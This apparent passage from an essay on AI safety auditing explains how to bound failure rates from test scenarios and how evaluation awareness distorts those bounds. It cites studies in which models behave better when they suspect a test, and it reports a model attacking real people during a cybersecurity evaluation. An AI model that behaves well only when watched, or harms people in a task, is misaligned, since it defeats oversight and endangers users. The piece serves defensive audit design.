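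In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the reactor assessors restart testing with a new sequence of demands after each repair. AI developers have at least as much reason to do this, because a fix tuned to one benchmark may hardly work on another, as Chen and colleagues found for prompt injection.

Reuse can also be indirect. Suppose the developer prepares five versions of the fix, all of which leave a failure rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 scenarios. The chance that at least one version passes is 22%, compared with 4.9% for a single version. The developer can use these results to choose a version, but the auditor should then test it on scenarios the developer did not use to make the choice. Auditors also need to keep their scenarios private, because published scenarios may end up in the next model's training data.

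### Models that recognise tests

Even fresh, independent scenarios may mislead if the model can tell that they are tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways it can affect behaviour. A model may have overfitted to features that tests happen to share, or it may behave differently in tests because doing so serves some aim. A feature that is more common in tests than in real use, such as tidy prompts or an unusually convenient temptation, is enough for either to happen, even if the model does not recognise every test.

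Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of the runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examine each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to connect this awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation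 awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema argues that the company published almost nothing about how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look better or worse.

Without that information, we can't tell how much the 96% matters. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and never suspects one in real use, then only 12 of the 300 scenarios are informative and the upper bound is about 22%. But if it suspects a test just as often with real users, or behaves the same way regardless, the bound stays at 0.99%. Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

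A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are an unreliable measure of how well it can recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An auditor who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

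### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Researchers have measured the effect by changing what a model believes about its situation, and the results are mixed. The most striking one comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Claude models were given a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%.

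This result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Both versions were tests, so the rate in real use may be higher than 34%. Still, if an audit understated real failures by the same factor of about five, the bound from 300 clean tests would be 5% instead of 1%.

Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. In an earlier study, researchers altered models' internal activity to change their awareness of being tested, and the size and direction of the resulting shift in safety-related behaviour varied between models. Awareness also influenced covert actions in OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming experiments, so part of the large improvement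 reported may not carry over to real use.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model that is good at spotting tests does not necessarily behave differently in them. This may explain why the effect varies so much, and it means an auditor cannot apply a correction measured on one model to another. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

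Disagreements about whether an audit represents real use are hard to settle after the fact. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not part of the test. Newer models behaved better when investigators repeated the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

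Discarding every scenario that the model recognised as a test may leave only the least dangerous ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. Discarding scenarios also loosens the bound, to 1.7% if 43% of the 300 are removed and 171 remain.

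Failures during a test remain informative even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. Such a model could make the same mistake with real people, so they recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment. When a model believes it is in a simulation, a reviewer should be much more willing to discount a clean result than a failure.

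### How much riskier is real use?

One number can summarise all these differences between tests and real use. If a model fails m times as often in real use as in the audit, an upper bound from the audit has to be multiplied by m.

| m | Upper bound from 300 clean tests | With all 3,000 old tests as well | Clean tests needed to claim 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.091% | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.18% | about 6,000 |
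| 5 | 5.0% | 0.45% | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.91% | about 30,000 |

Even if the old tests count in full, the claim fails once real use is more than about 10% riskier than the tests. Disagreement about m can therefore matter more than disagreement about borrowing. Raising the weight of each old test from a half to one lowers the bound by a factor of 1.8, while raising m from 1 to 10 increases it by a factor of ten.

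Nobody knows m exactly, so the reviewer needs a prior for it too. Suppose a reviewer gives a 90% chance that m is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 10. With all 3,300 clean tests at full weight, the probability that the claim is true falls from 96.3% to 89.5%. Raising that probability to 95% would take about 3,800 more clean tests. Those tests would not change the reviewer's 10% doubt about m, because they measure only how the model behaves in tests.

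A developer with records of real use can estimate m from the unfixed model. If that model failed in 5% of tests and in 10% of a random sample of users' sessions, the estimate is 2. The reviewer can apply this estimate to the fixed model only if the fix reduced both rates by the same factor. A fix that mainly taught the model to recognise tests would lower the failure rate in the audit more than in real use, which would raise m.

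Another possibility is to reduce the model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. An auditor with access to a model's internals could repeat the audit this way and compare the failure rates. A large difference would be a clear warning, but finding none would be weaker evidence that the audit represents real use, because the method may not work as well on awareness that nobody deliberately trained.

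### What new data can correct

FDA's 2010 guidance advises device makers to collect a minimum amount of information in the new trial, however strong the borrowed evidence is, so that reviewers can check the prior and the statistical model. An AI reviewer could similarly reserve part of the audit for fresh cases drawn from real requests, with private details removed. About 300 cases would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate were 1%. A sample of this size would not establish the claimed failure rate of 0.1%, but it would expose a serious mismatch between the earlier tests and real use, provided the model did not recognise the cases as tests.

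The FDA's statistical check of exchangeability reveals little after a clean audit, but the auditor can apply the same idea to behaviour common enough to measure. If a model asks permission before deleting files in 60% of test sessions but only 35% of real ones, the tests do not represent real use for that behaviour. They may not represent it for rare failures either.

The most direct evidence about real use comes after release. The 2010 guidance allows a device maker to use the posterior from its trial as the prior for later monitoring, to the extent that the trial reflects how people use the device. Each new batch of results then updates the previous posterior.

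Data from real use can be far more efficient than further tests, because they also reduce the doubt about m. The reviewer who was 89.5% sure of the claim would need 3,800 more clean tests to reach 95%, but only about 390 clean cases from real use. If m were 10, the model would fail ten times as often in real use as in the tests, so a clean run of real cases counts heavily against that value.

These 390 cases count in full only if someone would have noticed every failure. If monitoring catches only half of the failures, the reviewer needs about 780 cases. Concealed mistakes are especially hard to catch, and monitoring may be getting less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than UK AISI had expected. The developer should therefore measure the detection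 rate with planted failures and keep measuring it as models change.

Learning from real use also exposes people to any remaining failures, so it suits failures that someone can catch and reverse. A staged release limits the harm, but the first users may be more careful than the public and may give the model easier work. If the developer then releases the model more widely or connects it to new tools, the cases collected so far will have come from different conditions. The reviewer must decide how much weight to give them, as with the 3,000 old tests.
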